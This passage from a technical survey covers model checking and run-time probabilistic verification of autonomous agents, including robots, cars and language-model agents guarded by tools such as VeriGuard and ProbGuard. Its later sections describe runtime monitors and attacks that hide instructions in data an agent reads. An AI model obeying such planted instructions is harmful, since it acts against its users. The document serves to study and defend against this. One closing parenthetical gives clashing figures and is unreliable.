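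The verified code also lacks two emergency procedures, one that keeps the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay and one that dissolves the platoon if the delay continues. When Kamali and colleagues added them, the agent had so many states that AJPF could not verify any property. A real platoon would need these procedures, so the method did not yet cover a complete agent.

In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) apply a similar split to three UK Highway Code rules for road junctions. They use Uppaal to help set time limits for the car's actions. They run the agent's program in the software framework that contains AJPF, which lets them trace when and how the agent selected each rule. They tested this in simulated traffic with signs and other road users, and describe the work as a proof of concept.

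### Working out the best choices in advance

Researchers at the University of Glasgow keep most of the choices that LISA removes. Their agents use CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a BDI language in which the agent may have to choose an event to handle, a plan for that event and an intention to advance. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2023) leave all these choices open and use a model checker to find the best ones.

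The method first turns the agent into a Markov decision process (MDP). A state consists of the waiting events, the agent's beliefs and its partly completed plans. Each rule of the agent's programming language that could apply in a state becomes an available action there. For example, if three plans suit an event, the MDP has three actions, one for selecting each plan. What the agent does in the world can have random results, such as a door that sometimes fails to open.

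Archibald and colleagues generate the states using bigraphs, which are diagrams, and rules that replace one pattern in a diagram with another. Rules can have weights, so if two rules with weights 3 and 1 can both apply, the first applies with probability 0.75. The program BigraphER applies the rules until it has found every reachable state, then exports the MDP to PRISM or to Storm, another probabilistic model checker.

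The model checker calculates the highest probability of success and finds a strategy that achieves it, a step called strategy synthesis. In earlier work on a robot that wraps products and takes them to storage, the Glasgow group wrote strategies by hand, such as handling tasks in a fixed order or taking turns.

An invented example shows how these can fail. A robot has to pack two products, each of which takes two steps. It must finish product A by step 2 and product B by step 4, or they spoil. If the robot takes turns, it finishes A at step 3, which is too late. If it follows a fixed order that starts with B, it finishes A at step 4. Only packing A and then B saves both, and a model checker finds this order because it considers every order. A programmer would also find it with two products, but doing so would be much harder with ten products and unreliable grippers.

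An agent could store the strategy and look up its choice in each state without running a model checker. If the model does not change, repeating the query at run time would produce a choice with the same probability of success, but more slowly. Run-time model checking is therefore worthwhile mainly when the agent learns something that changes the model, such as a pedestrian's speed, or when there are too many possible situations to solve in advance. This applies to the Sheffield car but may not apply to the mine-clearing boat, whose probabilities are fixed before the mission and whose MDP is fairly small. The boat's designers could probably have stored the best plan for every state in which it has a choice.

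*CAN-Verify* (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025) presents a tool that finds syntax errors in a CAN agent's program, runs the program and model checks it. *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues) checks agents in environments that can change at unpredictable moments, an approach closer to Dennis and colleagues' use of random inputs.

The work closest to LISA's run-time queries is *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (2025), in which Farrell, Ferrando and Xu build a complete Markov chain of the agent before deployment. During operation, a monitor reads the agent's logs, matches them to events in the model and updates the model to reflect the agent's progress. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate, for instance, how likely the agent is to finish its task now that it has selected plan A.

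The method avoids rebuilding the model, which is usually the slowest step, as it was for the mine-clearing boat. Farrell and colleagues expect the added delay to be negligible, but they were still measuring speed and scalability when they published the method. The results go to the agent's supervisors, who can step in before something goes wrong, but the agent does not use them to choose its next plan.

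### Generating the model with the agent's interpreter

In *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), Yang and Holvoet of KU Leuven look for a compromise between running the real code and translating it. Their language, vGOAL, describes agents through logical rules about their beliefs, goals and actions, and an interpreter uses this description to make the agent's decisions. The translator uses the same decision procedure to generate the model. Whenever it reaches a new state, it runs the procedure to find what the agent could do there. If it meets the same beliefs and current goals again, it reuses the earlier result. NuSMV then checks the model for properties in CTL, or Storm checks it for properties in PCTL.

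This gives a closer match than LISA's translation, which only processes the program's text. Yang and Holvoet also prove that the generated model is equivalent to the vGOAL description. They were motivated partly by AJPF's slowness, citing a comparison in which AJPF took 9 hours to verify a property that Spin verified in 65 seconds.

The method was tested on three mobile robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. The robots must never enter the same place at the same time or let their batteries run too low. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states and took 90 seconds to generate and less than 2 seconds to check with NuSMV. With three deliveries per robot, it had 45,743 states and took nearly 7 hours to generate, plus 24 minutes to check with NuSMV or 36 minutes with Storm. Generation time rose almost 280-fold, while the number of states rose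 25-fold.

Yang and Holvoet therefore suggest a quicker search for errors. It checks each robot alone with its different goals, and then all the robots together with one goal each, for every combination of goals. For the largest example, this meant checking 11 small models, which took 25 minutes instead of more than 7 hours. Any error it finds is real, but finding none does not prove that the full system is safe. It could miss a conflict that occurs only when one robot starts its second delivery while another is still on its first. The quick search is most useful while a designer is still changing the rules, and the full check can wait for the final version.

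Like the survey boat's program, the probabilistic version treats the agents' choices as random. If a robot has two possible actions and the designer has not given them probabilities, the translator assigns each a probability of 0.5. This may be acceptable for checking whether an error is possible, but the resulting probabilities are a poor guide to how a robot should choose.

### Which methods select actions

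Most of these methods run only before the agent starts. The agent then follows its own program and makes decisions without a model checker. The main exceptions are the Sheffield car, which queries PRISM while driving, and LISA's plan selection function, for which Izzo and colleagues propose such queries. Outside this group, Chandler and colleagues' small robot also uses a model checker to plan its manoeuvres, though without probabilities, and an online shield uses one to block risky actions. In the table, "logical" includes checks with clocks but no probabilities.

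| Approach | Kind of check | Agent code or model | When | Does a model checker select actions at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield car (MCMAS and PRISM) | Logical for the rules, probabilistic for the outcomes | Models | Rules before, outcomes during operation | Yes |
| LISA boat (PRISM) | Probabilistic | Model translated from the program | Before, and proposed during operation | Proposed |
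| AJPF with separate analysis of the physics | Logical | Agent code, with separate proofs about motion | Before | No |
| Two-stage verification (AJPF with Spin or PRISM) | Logical with Spin, probabilistic with PRISM | Model exported from the running code | Before | No |
| Platoons (AJPF and Uppaal) | Logical, with clocks in Uppaal | Agent code in AJPF, hand-built model in Uppaal | Before | No |
| Road junctions (AJPF's framework and Uppaal) | Logical, with clocks in Uppaal | Agent program and a timed model | Before | No |
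| CAN agents (BigraphER with PRISM or Storm) | Probabilistic | Model generated from the language's rules | Before | No, but the agent could follow a stored strategy |
| Operational monitoring of BDI agents | Probabilistic | Model built in advance and updated from logs | Built before, queried during operation | No, it informs supervisors |
| vGOAL (NuSMV and Storm) | Logical with NuSMV, probabilistic with Storm | Model generated by the agent's decision procedure | Before | No |

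## Keeping the run-time model accurate and fast enough

An agent that chooses its actions with a model checker needs accurate probabilities, and it needs the answer before it has to act. The Sheffield car's reasoning cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. If a query took two seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could cover 3 metres in that time, and the car should switch to stop mode at that distance.

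Much of the work on both problems comes from research on self-adaptive software, meaning programs that reconfigure themselves when conditions change. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, describe a loop of four stages: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Their example is a medical program that analyses a patient's data and can send an alarm. It relies on outside services that sometimes fail. The probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm must not exceed 0.005, and in their model it is

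(1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x*,

where *y* is the failure rate of the analysis service, 0.12 is the share of analyses that call for an alarm, and *x* is the failure rate of the alarm service. With *y* = 0.0015 and *x* = 0.04, the result is 0.0048. If monitoring shows that *x* has risen to 0.042, the result is just over 0.005, and the program looks for another alarm service. It may do so before any analysis has led to a failed alarm, because alarms that patients request themselves also provide data about *x*.

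According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, cloud systems use similar checks to decide when to add servers or how to share the load. A robot's model changes faster, and the robot's mistakes can injure people.

### Where the probabilities come from

The Sheffield car's designers assumed that a pedestrian walks on with probability 0.6. A designer could instead film pedestrians and count, but people in another parking lot may behave differently. The agent can also keep counting while it operates and combine the results with the original estimate. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the standard Bayesian formula for this, which is a weighted average:

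new estimate = *n*₀/(*n*₀ + *n*) × *p*₀ + *n*/(*n*₀ + *n*) × *k*/*n*.

Here *p*₀ is the original estimate, *n*₀ is the number of observations the designer considers it worth, and *k* is how many times the event happened in *n* new observations. Suppose the original estimate of 0.6 is worth 20 observations, and then 27 of 30 pedestrians walk on. The new estimate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78. If the original estimate were worth 200 observations, the new one would be only 0.64. An overconfident designer can therefore delay the correction for a long time.

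Behaviour also changes, for example when a school day ends. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) therefore give old observations less weight. They divide each observation's weight by *α* for every unit of time that passes. With *α* = 1.1 and one observation per second, an observation loses half its weight in about seven seconds.

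Their formula gives the original estimate too little influence as observations accumulate, because it counts all of them, including those that have almost no weight left. After 1,000 observations, the original estimate hardly affects the result, even though the average effectively depends on only about 20 recent observations. If the true probability is 0.6, the result will typically be off by about 0.1. Using the sum of the remaining weights instead of the number of observations would let the original estimate make the result less variable.

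An agent that collects its own data may also gather too little about some of its actions. Pedestrians react to what the car does, so the model needs separate probabilities for driving on, slowing and stopping. A car that nearly always slows down will learn almost nothing about how people react when it drives on or stops.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the answer

A single number hides how much evidence there is for it. Suppose 60 of 100 recorded pedestrians kept walking. The usual 95% interval for the true probability is

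0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100),

or about 0.50 to 0.70. Suppose also that a collision happens only if the pedestrian keeps walking and is not paying attention, and that 40% of those who keep walking are inattentive. The estimated risk is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which satisfies a bound of 0.25. But the interval for the risk runs from about 0.20 to 0.28, so the true risk may break the bound. With the same proportion of walkers, it would take about 1,500 recorded pedestrians to bring the upper end below 0.25. If the 0.4 also came from only 100 observations, the risk could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.35.

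Errors can also grow during the calculation. If a robot repeats an action 50 times, a risk of 0.01 each time gives a total risk of 0.39, and a risk of 0.02 gives 0.64.

An interval Markov decision process (interval MDP) has a range for each probability in place of a single value. The model checker then finds the worst case that the ranges allow. In this invented example, the risk depends on how a pedestrian reacts:

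| Reaction | Range of probability | Collision risk afterwards | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.05–0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Walks on | 0.50–0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Moves behind another vehicle | 0.20–0.40 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The checker first gives every reaction its lowest probability, which adds up to 0.75. It then distributes the remaining 0.25, starting with the most dangerous reaction. Walking on gets 0.20, which brings it to its maximum, and moving over gets the last 0.05. The worst-case risk is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.075. Starting with the safest reaction instead gives the best case, 0.057. The checker repeats this calculation in every state during value iteration, so an interval MDP takes only slightly more work per state than an ordinary one. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), demonstrates Storm's support for interval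 MDPs. Storm can also be used from Python, which makes it easier to build into other software.

Whether a probability range includes zero can change the worst-case result. If a pedestrian blocking a space moves away in each step with a probability between 0.01 and 0.5, a car that waits is certain to reach the space eventually. If the range is 0 to 0.5, the pedestrian may never move, so the worst-case probability of reaching the space is 0. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) extend standard techniques for a large class of temporal properties to interval MDPs, and find a sharp distinction that depends on the structure of the intervals. They also derive probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples.

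Interval models can make the answer too pessimistic when the same unknown appears several times. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that parametric models, unlike interval models, can express such dependencies. Suppose a collision happens if the pedestrian walks on at first and then stops in front of the car. If the probability of walking on is the same unknown *p* both times, the risk is *p*(1 − *p*), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25 when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.7. An interval model can use a different value for each decision, so it returns a range of 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3) to 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5). An agent that allows a risk of at most 0.3 would then reject an acceptable action.

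### Updating the intervals on a robot

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, update intervals during a mission. Their robot works with rates, meaning the average number of events per unit of time. The designer gives a range for the original rate and a range for how much observation time it is worth. The method returns the lowest and highest results that any combination of these allows. Suppose the designer puts a failure rate at 0.01 to 0.02 per minute and considers this worth 10 to 100 minutes of observation:

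| New observations | Observed rate | Updated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 60 minutes | 0.017 | 0.013–0.019 |
| 3 failures in 50 minutes | 0.060 | 0.027–0.053 |

The first observations agree with the designer's estimate, so the range narrows. The second ones contradict it, so the range moves up and widens to reflect the conflict. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies a related rule to probabilities, giving the old interval less weight when new data fall outside it. That method assumes that the designer already knows all the states and transitions, so updating cannot, for example, add a cyclist to a model that contains only pedestrians.

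Simple counts don't work for events that have never happened. If a robot has caused no damage in 100 missions, the estimated probability is 0, and the model checker will treat damage as impossible. Zhao and colleagues instead ask the designer for partial knowledge. In their example, the designer is about 88% sure that the rate of serious damage is below roughly 10⁻⁸ and 98% sure that it is below roughly 10⁻⁷. The method then considers every probability distribution that fits these statements. Their formula gives a highest estimate of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ even after 100 units of time without damage, which is thousands of times higher than 10⁻⁸. Almost all of that estimate comes from the remaining 2%, which covers rates of any size, so a designer who can justify an upper limit on the rate should include it.

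The approach was tested in a simulation of an underwater robot that inspects six chains anchoring floating wind turbines. If growth hides a chain from view, the robot can clean the chain with a water jet or skip it. A plan is acceptable if the probability of serious damage is at most 0.05 and the expected energy use is no more than the battery holds. Among the acceptable plans, the robot chooses one that cleans the most chains.

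The robot repeats the check before every cleaning attempt. At the third chain, all eight plans that included cleaning it were acceptable at first. Seven were left after one failed attempt and five after a second, because each failure used energy and changed the estimated rates. The third attempt succeeded. If no plan had been acceptable, the robot would have skipped the chain. Model checking took nearly all the computing time, and the time it took roughly doubled with each additional chain still to visit. Updating the estimates took almost no time.

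### Formulas prepared in advance

To make a run-time check faster, a designer first needs to know whether building the model or checking it takes longer. For the mine-clearing boat, PRISM took 38 seconds to build the model and only 2 seconds to check it, but in other models checking takes longer. If only the probabilities change between checks, the agent can avoid both steps.

Parametric model checking does this by replacing the changeable probabilities with letters and working out a formula before deployment. At run time, the agent fills in the current values. Gerasimou and Zhao's example is a fruit-picking robot. It gets into position with probability *p*, fails to pick the fruit with probability *q*, and after a failed pick tries again with probability *r*. If *x* is the probability of eventually picking the fruit, then

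*x* = *p* × ((1 − *q*) + *q* × *r* × *x*), so *x* = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pqr*).

With *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the robot succeeds with probability 0.79. If wet leaves raise *q* to 0.4, the same formula immediately gives 0.66. For a larger model, a program eliminates the states one by one in much the same way.

In *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011) proposed this division of work for software that has to react to changes. They later measured its speed in *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, using 128 random Markov chains with 50 to 500 states. Each chain had about 40 changeable probabilities, spread across four states. Filling in the formula took almost the same time for every size of model. PRISM and another model checker, MRMC, took orders of magnitude longer, even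 without counting the time PRISM needs to build the model.

Working out the formula can be slow. One of their algorithms took 136 seconds on average, and up to 331, for random models with 30 states and 30 parameters. For models with 100 states and 10 parameters, an older program called PARAM almost always took more than five hours, while their equation-based method took tens of seconds at most. They conclude that the approach is practical only if the designer can predict which probabilities will change and these are a small fraction of the total.

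For LISA, the formula can also become exponentially larger when the model is an MDP. A designer could avoid this by fixing the agent's later choices, which leaves a Markov chain with its own formula for each permitted action. The score is then no longer the best the agent could achieve, but it is correct for an agent that chooses that way.

### A formula for a dressing robot

Rafiq and colleagues apply the method to a robot arm that helps people put on a jacket. The jacket can snag, and the robot can then ask the person for help, try to free it or abort. Their formula for the probability that a snag gets worse undetected is

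(99 − 98*d* − 100*dm*) / (100 − 88*d*),

where *d* is the probability of noticing a possible snag and *m* is the probability of continuing to watch it without acting. With *m* = 0.1, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the risk from 0.80 to 0.09. The robot becomes more cautious or aborts when the risk exceeds 0.5.

Rafiq and colleagues plot this formula for values of *m* up to 1, but it holds only up to 0.12. The formula matches their published model if the robot acts on a possible snag with probability 0.88, and the probabilities of acting and of continuing to watch cannot add up to more than 1. With *d* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.5, the formula returns a "probability" of −1.6. A model checker would normally reject such inputs, but a formula still returns a number. An agent that uses a formula therefore has to check that its estimates are possible before substituting them.

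A precomputed formula also inherits any mistake in the model. One requirement is that the robot completes the task with probability at least 0.9. In the published model, the robot eventually starts again after aborting, so it is certain to complete the task, and the requirement holds even if most attempts fail. Making the model stop after one attempt would fix this. Rafiq and colleagues report no timings for the run-time step, but evaluating formulas of this size should easily fit into a reasoning cycle.

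Formulas also help to find the original estimates. An expert may not know how often a robot fails to pick a fruit, but may know that it completed 80% of its last 200 missions in an average of 4.75 seconds. Gerasimou and Zhao's program searches for probabilities that reproduce such figures and uses them to predict unmeasured quantities such as energy use. However, several combinations of probabilities can fit the same figures. An 80% success rate could mean that positioning succeeds 80% of the time and picking never fails, or that positioning succeeds 90% of the time, picking fails 18.5% of the time, and the robot retries half its failures. In the second case, the arm attempts 23% more picks per fruit and uses correspondingly more energy. The average mission time narrows the possibilities, but two averages generally cannot determine three unknowns.

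### Reusing earlier work

If the agent does have to run a model checker, it can save the results. Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks, in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*, simulate an underwater vehicle that chooses its speed and which sensors to switch on every five seconds. They combine three techniques:

- Caching stores recent results, so that the vehicle can look up an answer if the same values occur again.
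- Lookahead uses idle time to check situations close to the present one, which are likely to occur next.
- Nearly-optimal reconfiguration stops searching when it finds an acceptable configuration that is almost as good as the best ones seen so far.

With three sensors whose rates normally varied by up to 2%, caching, alone or with either of the other techniques, cut the number of checks per decision to 5–8% of the usual number. When the rates varied by up to 10%, caching cut it to 34% and caching with lookahead to 18%, not counting the checks done in idle time. This required a cache that could hold a million results. Stopping early saved about as much with a smaller cache, but the configurations it chose cost 28% more on average than the best ones.

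Measurements are rarely exactly the same twice, so a cache has to round them, and how a car rounds them affects safety. If the car rounds a distance of 3.3 metres up to 3.5, it looks up the answer for a pedestrian who is further away than the real one. It should instead round distances down and round the pedestrian's speed towards the more dangerous value.

Incremental checking helps when the structure of the model changes. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska, Qu (one of LISA's designers) and colleagues, describes how to do this. Suppose a device sends *K* messages before it moves on, and *K* changes from 3 to 5. The rule "send another message if fewer than *K* have gone out" gives a different result only when the device has sent three or four messages, and the rule for moving on changes only at three and five. The program therefore re-examines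 the states where three, four or five messages have been sent, adds any new states that follow from them and keeps the rest of the model. It then checks the new model starting from the best strategy for the old one, which is often still nearly right.

In their best example, this made building the models 10 to 12 times faster. Checking became at most about twice as fast, and in two of the test series it became slightly slower. Even in the best example, building took about 0.4 seconds per model in the smallest test series, or four of the Sheffield car's reasoning cycles. If only the probabilities change, an agent can save more time by recalculating just the affected parts of the model. Calinescu and colleagues report that one such incremental method reduced checking time by up to a factor of about 100.

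### Sampling instead of checking every path

Statistical model checking avoids building the model. According to PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, the program generates many random paths from the model's description, tests the property on each and calculates an approximate result. If 24 of 100 simulated encounters end in a collision, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.24.

The number of paths depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of states. By a standard formula, about 740 paths are enough to get within 0.05 of the true probability with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to get within 0.01. Estimating small risks takes many more paths. For example, the agent would need about 128,000 to estimate a collision probability of 0.003 to within a tenth of its value. Sampling is therefore better suited to estimating the probability of common events, such as finding a parking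 space, than of rare ones, such as hitting a person.

Statistical model checking requires every choice in the model to have a rule or a probability, because a random path cannot show what the best or worst choice would have been. A running agent can stop it at any time and still get an estimate with a known margin of error, whereas most exact methods produce nothing useful if the agent interrupts them while they are building the model.

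### When no answer arrives in time

An agent needs an action ready in case the model checker is late. Before it starts a query, it can use a stored result, a formula or a fixed rule such as "slow down" to pick a provisional action. It then gives the model checker a time limit shorter than the reasoning cycle and changes its action only if the answer arrives before the limit. Calinescu and colleagues similarly recommend having a catalogue of possible reactions available at run time. In Rafiq and colleagues' design, a separate low-level controller slows the arm, reduces its force or stops it without waiting for the high-level calculation.

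The designer should include this case in the design-time check by adding a variable for "the answer is late", which can be true or false in any cycle. The logical model checker then tests the fallback rules along with the others. Stopping is not always a good fallback, because a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that drives on.

A late answer can also do harm if the agent uses it, because it describes a situation that no longer exists. If a query regularly takes half a second, the agent can start the model from where it expects the pedestrian to be half a second later, but this adds another prediction that can be wrong.

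Average times are a poor guide to whether a check is fast enough. A model with five pedestrians usually has far more states than a model with one, so a check is most likely to finish too late when many pedestrians are nearby. The agent would then rely on its fallback in the situations where it most needs a good prediction. Designers should measure the slowest checks in the most crowded scenes the car may meet, and choose a fallback that suits those scenes.

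## Agents built on language models

The methods described so far require a designer to write down the agent's possible actions and the conditions for them. Izzo and colleagues could use PRISM to check whether "go left" and "go right" ever coincide because their agent's program contains both. Many newer agents instead use a language model to choose actions. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly drawing the next piece from learned probabilities. The agent's software sends the model a prompt with the goal, a list of tools and a record of events so far. The model returns an action, such as opening a fridge or sending an email, and the software carries it out.

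An agent built on a language model has no finite rule set to check for consistency. A designer can write "never leave the stove unattended" in the prompt, but the model may misinterpret the instruction or fail to follow it, so consistent instructions do not guarantee consistent behaviour. The same prompt can also lead to different actions on different runs. Translating the whole agent into PRISM's language would require an explicit model, which *AgentAssay* (2026) calls infeasible because natural language gives the agent an effectively infinite number of states. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies Markov chains and PCTL to language models, but it measures how readily a model produces harmful output, not the consequences of an agent's actions.

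Engineers can still check the software around the model before deployment, and they can build a model of the agent's behaviour by observing it.

### What engineers can check beforehand

Some agents follow a fixed workflow, a graph that determines which component may run next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a tool called AgentProof that checks such graphs. Of 18 workflows checked, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy about human approval. Checking graphs with up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second. This kind of checking does not work for an agent that plans as it runs.

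A company's rules about tool use are also finite. Oracle's *From AI Assistance to Governed AI Action* describes an architecture that analyses policies offline for problems such as conflicts and unreachable rules, then evaluates each proposed action against the policies. The offline analysis is the closest counterpart to Qu and Veres's consistency check, although it covers only what the agent may do, not how it reasons.

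If the language model writes a complete plan before acting, a model checker can examine the plan once it is translated into a formal language. But this translation is error-prone, and an error can lead the checker to approve a dangerous plan. In a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated planning problems into valid code 96.1% of the time, but the code had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

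### Proving the guard code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, verify a piece of code that stands between the language model and its tools. Suppose a company wants its agent to email only company addresses. VeriGuard proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions that the function must satisfy.
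2. The software looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available.
3. It generates test cases, and the language model corrects the function until it passes.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies its conditions for every permitted input. If the proof fails, the language model tries again.
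5. During operation, the function checks each action before the agent carries it out.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark in which attackers manipulate agents, for example by hiding instructions in data that the agent reads. With the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none with VeriGuard. The agent completed 63.3% of its tasks.

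The proof may have contributed little to this result. When the components were added one at a time, the attack rate fell to zero before the proof step. Asking a language model directly whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. Much of the gap between this and VeriGuard's completion rate probably arises because VeriGuard blocks the tool call and also tells the agent which policy it broke, so the agent can plan again. When VeriGuard blocked calls without an explanation, the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks. A proof is still useful for inputs that no benchmark contains.

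A language model also writes the conditions before the proof, and the user has to check them by hand. During operation, another language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text, and these inputs can be wrong. In an example from VeriGuard's prompts, the text asks for an email to two people but gives an address for only one, yet the expected output contains addresses for both. If the language model guesses a company address, the function will correctly approve it, even if the email then goes to a private address.

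*VerAct* (Nguyen) also lets a language model propose actions, which a symbolic checker then verifies. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, these agents succeeded without violating a constraint 80.1% of the time, compared with 15.4% for agents using guards made of generated code. Results for generated guards therefore seem to depend heavily on the task and implementation.

Some policy conditions are inherently uncertain. *ShieldAgent* describes a system that extracts rules from policy documents and organises them into probabilistic "rule circuits". Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation without assuming that errors are independent. Suppose private data leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and one misses 5% of cases while the other misses 4%.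 If their errors were independent, the risk would be 0.2%. But both might fail on the same unusual wording, so the risk could be as high as 4%.

VeriGuard's design-time proof covers only a filter, whereas the Sheffield car's design-time check covers the rules that produce its actions. At run time, the car predicts where its actions lead, but VeriGuard checks each action without predicting anything. It may therefore permit both lighting a stove and fetching a parcel, even though together they can cause a fire.

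### Learning a model from past runs

Predictions of this kind are rare for language-model agents. Of the 38 studies Dantas and colleagues surveyed, they classify 13 as based on temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, as probabilistic. They name only one other system that applies probabilistic model checking to such agents' plans, AgentGuard, which is not among the 38. VeriPlan seems to be another. They classify it under temporal logic, but according to *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), it uses PRISM to check generated plans against users' constraints. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, they found that the original search had missed some eligible work, including AgentGuard.

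Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build their model in five steps:

1. An expert chooses statements that matter for safety, such as "stove on", "agent in kitchen" and "away too long". Each combination of true and false is an abstract state. The expert also rules out impossible states and transitions.
2. The agent performs its tasks many times, and the software converts each run into a sequence of abstract states, called a trace.
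3. The software counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into the probabilities of a DTMC.
4. PRISM calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, P=? [G ¬unsafe], from each state.
5. During operation, the monitor identifies the current state and intervenes if its safety probability is below a threshold *θ*. In other words, it intervenes when the risk is above 1 − *θ*.

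An intervention can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

In an invented example, a household robot cooks 70 times. Altogether it is in the kitchen with the stove on 100 times, counting returns. It finishes cooking 60 times and leaves the room 40 times. After leaving, it comes back 30 times and stays away too long 10 times. Let *x* be the risk in the kitchen and *y* the risk after leaving. Then

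*x* = 0.4*y* and *y* = 0.25 + 0.75*x*,

so *x* is about 0.14, which matches the 10 bad runs out of 70, and *y* is about 0.36. The safety probabilities are 0.86 and 0.64. With *θ* = 0.7, the monitor intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. With *θ* = 0.9, it intervenes whenever the stove is on, and with *θ* = 0.5 it does nothing until it is too late.

Simple counting would treat any transition that never occurred as impossible. Wang and colleagues therefore add one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible:

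probability = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ),

where *n*ᵢⱼ counts the moves from state *i* to state *j*, *n*ᵢ counts all moves from *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of possible next states. This has a large effect on rarely visited states. If a state has two possible successors and the agent has left it safely all three times, the model still gives the unsafe successor a probability of 1/5.

Unlike LISA's MDP, this model has no open choices. It predicts what the agent usually does next, so it can show that a situation is risky but cannot rank the available actions. Because the probabilities stay fixed during operation, Wang and colleagues can store the result for every state and look it up at run time.

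### How many runs the model needs

Wang and colleagues use an existing theorem to decide when they have enough data. It requires the number of visits *n*ᵢ to every state to satisfy

*n*ᵢ ≥ (1.1*B*)² × (2/*ε*²) × ln(2|*S*|/*δ*) × [1/4 − (*m* − 2*ε*/3)²].

Here |*S*| is the number of states, and *m* is the largest distance between 1/2 and any observed transition frequency from state *i*. The "conditioning number" *B* measures how much small errors in the transitions can grow in the final answer. If the condition holds, the calculated safety probability is within *ε* of the true one with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

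The guarantee requires that the next state depend only on the current abstract state, that the expert's list of possible transitions be complete, and that the traces come from the same agent and the same mix of tasks as in deployment. The theorem covers only certain properties, such as reaching or avoiding a state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover errors caused by badly chosen states.

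They report that their household models need between 530 and about 100,000 traces for *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, with *B* between 1 and 481. The upper figure seems too low, because with *B* = 481 the formula requires more than 12 million visits to every state. Each of the 100,000 traces would have to visit every state over 120 times.

In their driving models, the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of steps, which raises *B* to between 10 million and 100 million. For these models they stop adding one to the counts, so they treat a transition missing from the traces as impossible. They accept a narrower guarantee that needs 185 to 1,016 traces.

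All the experiments used 30 traces per task or driving scenario, fewer than either guarantee requires. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

The first assumption can fail even with unlimited data. One traffic rule requires a car to start within 10 seconds of a green light if nothing is in the way. The monitor adds a countdown of 100 steps to the model and records a violation if the car has not started by the end of the countdown. Suppose a car always starts after two to four seconds, or 30 steps on average, and so never breaks the rule. The Markov chain does not record how long the car has been waiting, so it gives the car a 1/30 chance of starting in each step. The calculated probability of missing the deadline is then (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 3%.

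### Results in the household and on the road

In the household tests, a simulated robot used the language model GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn in the prompt, *θ* = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

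Stopping at *θ* = 0.7 left 13% of the unsafe runs and 34% of the completed tasks. Switching the robot off at the start of randomly chosen runs would reduce both by the same proportion, so the predictions contain useful information. Warnings offer a better compromise, as they removed 65% of the unsafe runs and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks, although one run in seven was still unsafe. (Dantas and colleagues give 80.4% as the completion rate, which was 47.74%.)

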